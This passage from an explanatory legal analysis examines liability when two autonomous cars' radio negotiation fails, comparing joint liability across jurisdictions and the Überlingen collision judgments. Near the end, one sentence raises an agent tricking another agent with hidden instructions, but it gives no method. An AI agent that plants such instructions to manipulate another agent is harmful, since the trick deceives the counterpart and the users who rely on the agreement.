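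| A technical supervisor | Negligence | That the supervisor was careless and this caused her injury |
| The maker of the radio unit | Product liability | That the unit was defective and the defect caused her injury |

The claims against the keepers are by far the easiest, because Mia doesn't have to explain the lost message and can leave that argument to the insurers.

P's maker has the weaker position in that argument, because P treated silence as permission to go even though radio messages often get lost. A court could find evidence that a safer design was available in the later version of Casimiro and colleagues' intersection protocol, in which grants no longer end after a fixed time. But L's maker may also be liable for a defect if L sent its request only once, since repeating it every tenth of a second would have taken almost no extra resources.

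The supervisors probably had no time to intervene. The supplier of the radio unit is unlikely to be liable unless the unit malfunctioned, since even a working radio loses messages.

Say the court attributes 70% of the accident to P and 30% to L, and Mia's loss is €100,000. In Germany she can collect the full amount from P's insurer, even though two cars were involved, and P's insurer can then recover €30,000 from L's insurer. Each insurer may try to recover its share from the maker of the car it insures.

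In some US states it could. The next table shows how much Mia could collect from P's side if L's side had no money. The amounts are the same, in local currency, with an assumed split of 60,000 for financial losses, such as medical bills, and 40,000 for pain and suffering. For the US states, P's side means P's maker.

| Place | Most that Mia can collect from P's side | Reason |
| --- | --- | --- |
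| Germany | 100,000 | Each liable party owes the injured person the full amount |
| Great Britain | 100,000 | P's insurer is liable even if P only partly caused the accident |
| California | 88,000 | P's maker owes all the financial loss but only 70% of the rest |
| Arizona | 70,000 | P's maker generally owes only its own share |

The cars' agreement is unlikely to be a contract. Their owners exchanged nothing of value, and drivers who wave each other through don't normally mean to create legal obligations. An auction in which one car pays another for the right to go first would be more likely to create a contract, but Mia would have little reason to rely on it when she has simpler claims.

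### The judgments after Überlingen

No court seems to have decided a case like Mia's, but several have dealt with the Überlingen collision, in which the computers of the two aircraft had coordinated correctly. The BFU report on the collision was not meant to assign blame or liability, which left that to prosecutors and claimants in several countries.

The criminal case concerned Skyguide, the Swiss air navigation service. The controller on duty never stood trial, because a relative of the victims killed him in 2004. Prosecutors charged eight other employees. *The Überlingen Case* (Starrantino and Finocchiaro, 2012) reports that a court in Bülach convicted four of them in September 2007. Three managers received suspended one-year prison sentences, and another employee received a suspended fine. The court found that they could have corrected known safety problems but did not. It acquitted the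 other four, and nobody appealed.

The families also sought compensation from Skyguide. Some first sued it in Barcelona, together with Bashkirian Airlines, the operator of the Tupolev, according to swissinfo.ch. The Spanish court reportedly decided it had no jurisdiction, and the families of 30 victims then sued in Switzerland. Many relatives considered Skyguide's offers too low. The Swiss Federal Court eventually rejected a final appeal by 51 of them, finding that the amounts matched those in comparable cases, swissinfo.ch reported.

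The airline sued Germany because the collision happened in German airspace. In July 2006 a court in Constance held the German state responsible, ruling that Germany had never effectively transferred to Switzerland the task of keeping German airspace safe (DW, *Germany Found Responsible for 2002 Mid-Air Collision*, 2006). The airline wanted €2.6 million and protection from claims by third parties such as the families (AviationPros, *Germany to Pay Damages to Russian Airline for 2002 Collision*), but the court did not set an amount. Germany appealed, and the two sides reportedly settled in 2013 before a higher court ruled.

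The most relevant cases are those against Honeywell and ACSS, the makers of the collision avoidance system. The families of 30 victims first sued in the United States, but a judge decided that a court abroad was more suitable, and the case moved to Barcelona. Under an international convention, the Spanish courts applied the law of each company's home state, which was New Jersey for Honeywell and Arizona for ACSS.

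The three Spanish courts reached different results:

- In 2010 the first court found that the pilot's guide did not make clear that the computer's advice took priority over a controller's. It awarded about $10.5 million but rejected the claim that the computer's reversal logic was defective.
- In 2012 the appeal court found the logic defective as well. It held the makers solely responsible and raised the total to $66.5 million, according to Starrantino and Finocchiaro.
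- In 2015 Spain's Supreme Court partly reversed that decision. The Tribunal Supremo's *Sentencia 649/2014, de 13 de enero de 2015* (2015) held the makers liable for the inadequate instructions but not for the design.

The makers escaped liability for the design because aviation authorities had approved it and the companies were not allowed to change it. The new European directive contains a similar defence for defects that result from complying with legal requirements. That defence would probably help the makers of negotiating cars much less, since no law currently prescribes how their cars must negotiate, and a voluntary industry standard is not a legal requirement.

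The Tribunal Supremo rejected the makers' further argument that they had not created the danger. If a product is meant to protect people from somebody else's mistake and fails to do so because of a defect, the maker can be liable for the resulting harm. The same reasoning could apply to a car whose negotiating software is supposed to prevent collisions.

The court also accepted that Swiss air traffic control had made numerous serious errors. Under Arizona law, liable parties generally pay only their own share, so the court halved the damages that ACSS owed. New Jersey law did not allow Honeywell the same reduction for the fault of someone outside the lawsuit. The two companies were treated differently because of where they were based, although both had made the same kind of equipment to the same required logic.

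### Questions no court has decided

No court seems to have decided in a reported judgment how *Quoine* applies when one or both agents are language models. It is also unclear what happens if one agent tricks the other with hidden instructions. The user who benefits may not have known about the trick, so a court would have to decide whether the agent's behaviour is enough to undo the contract.

It is uncertain whether a permission sent by one car to another changes who legally has the right of way. If P grants L priority, an injured cyclist who knew nothing of the message could still rely on the ordinary traffic rules. In a dispute between P and L, a court might treat P's broken promise as evidence of fault, but it might also ask why L did not check that the road was clear.

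Apparently no court has yet had to decide a case in which a driver or remote supervisor overruled an agreement between two cars without knowing that it existed. If the car gave a warning, the person would find it hard to deny responsibility. Failure to give one could itself be a defect, as the unclear pilot's guide was after Überlingen.
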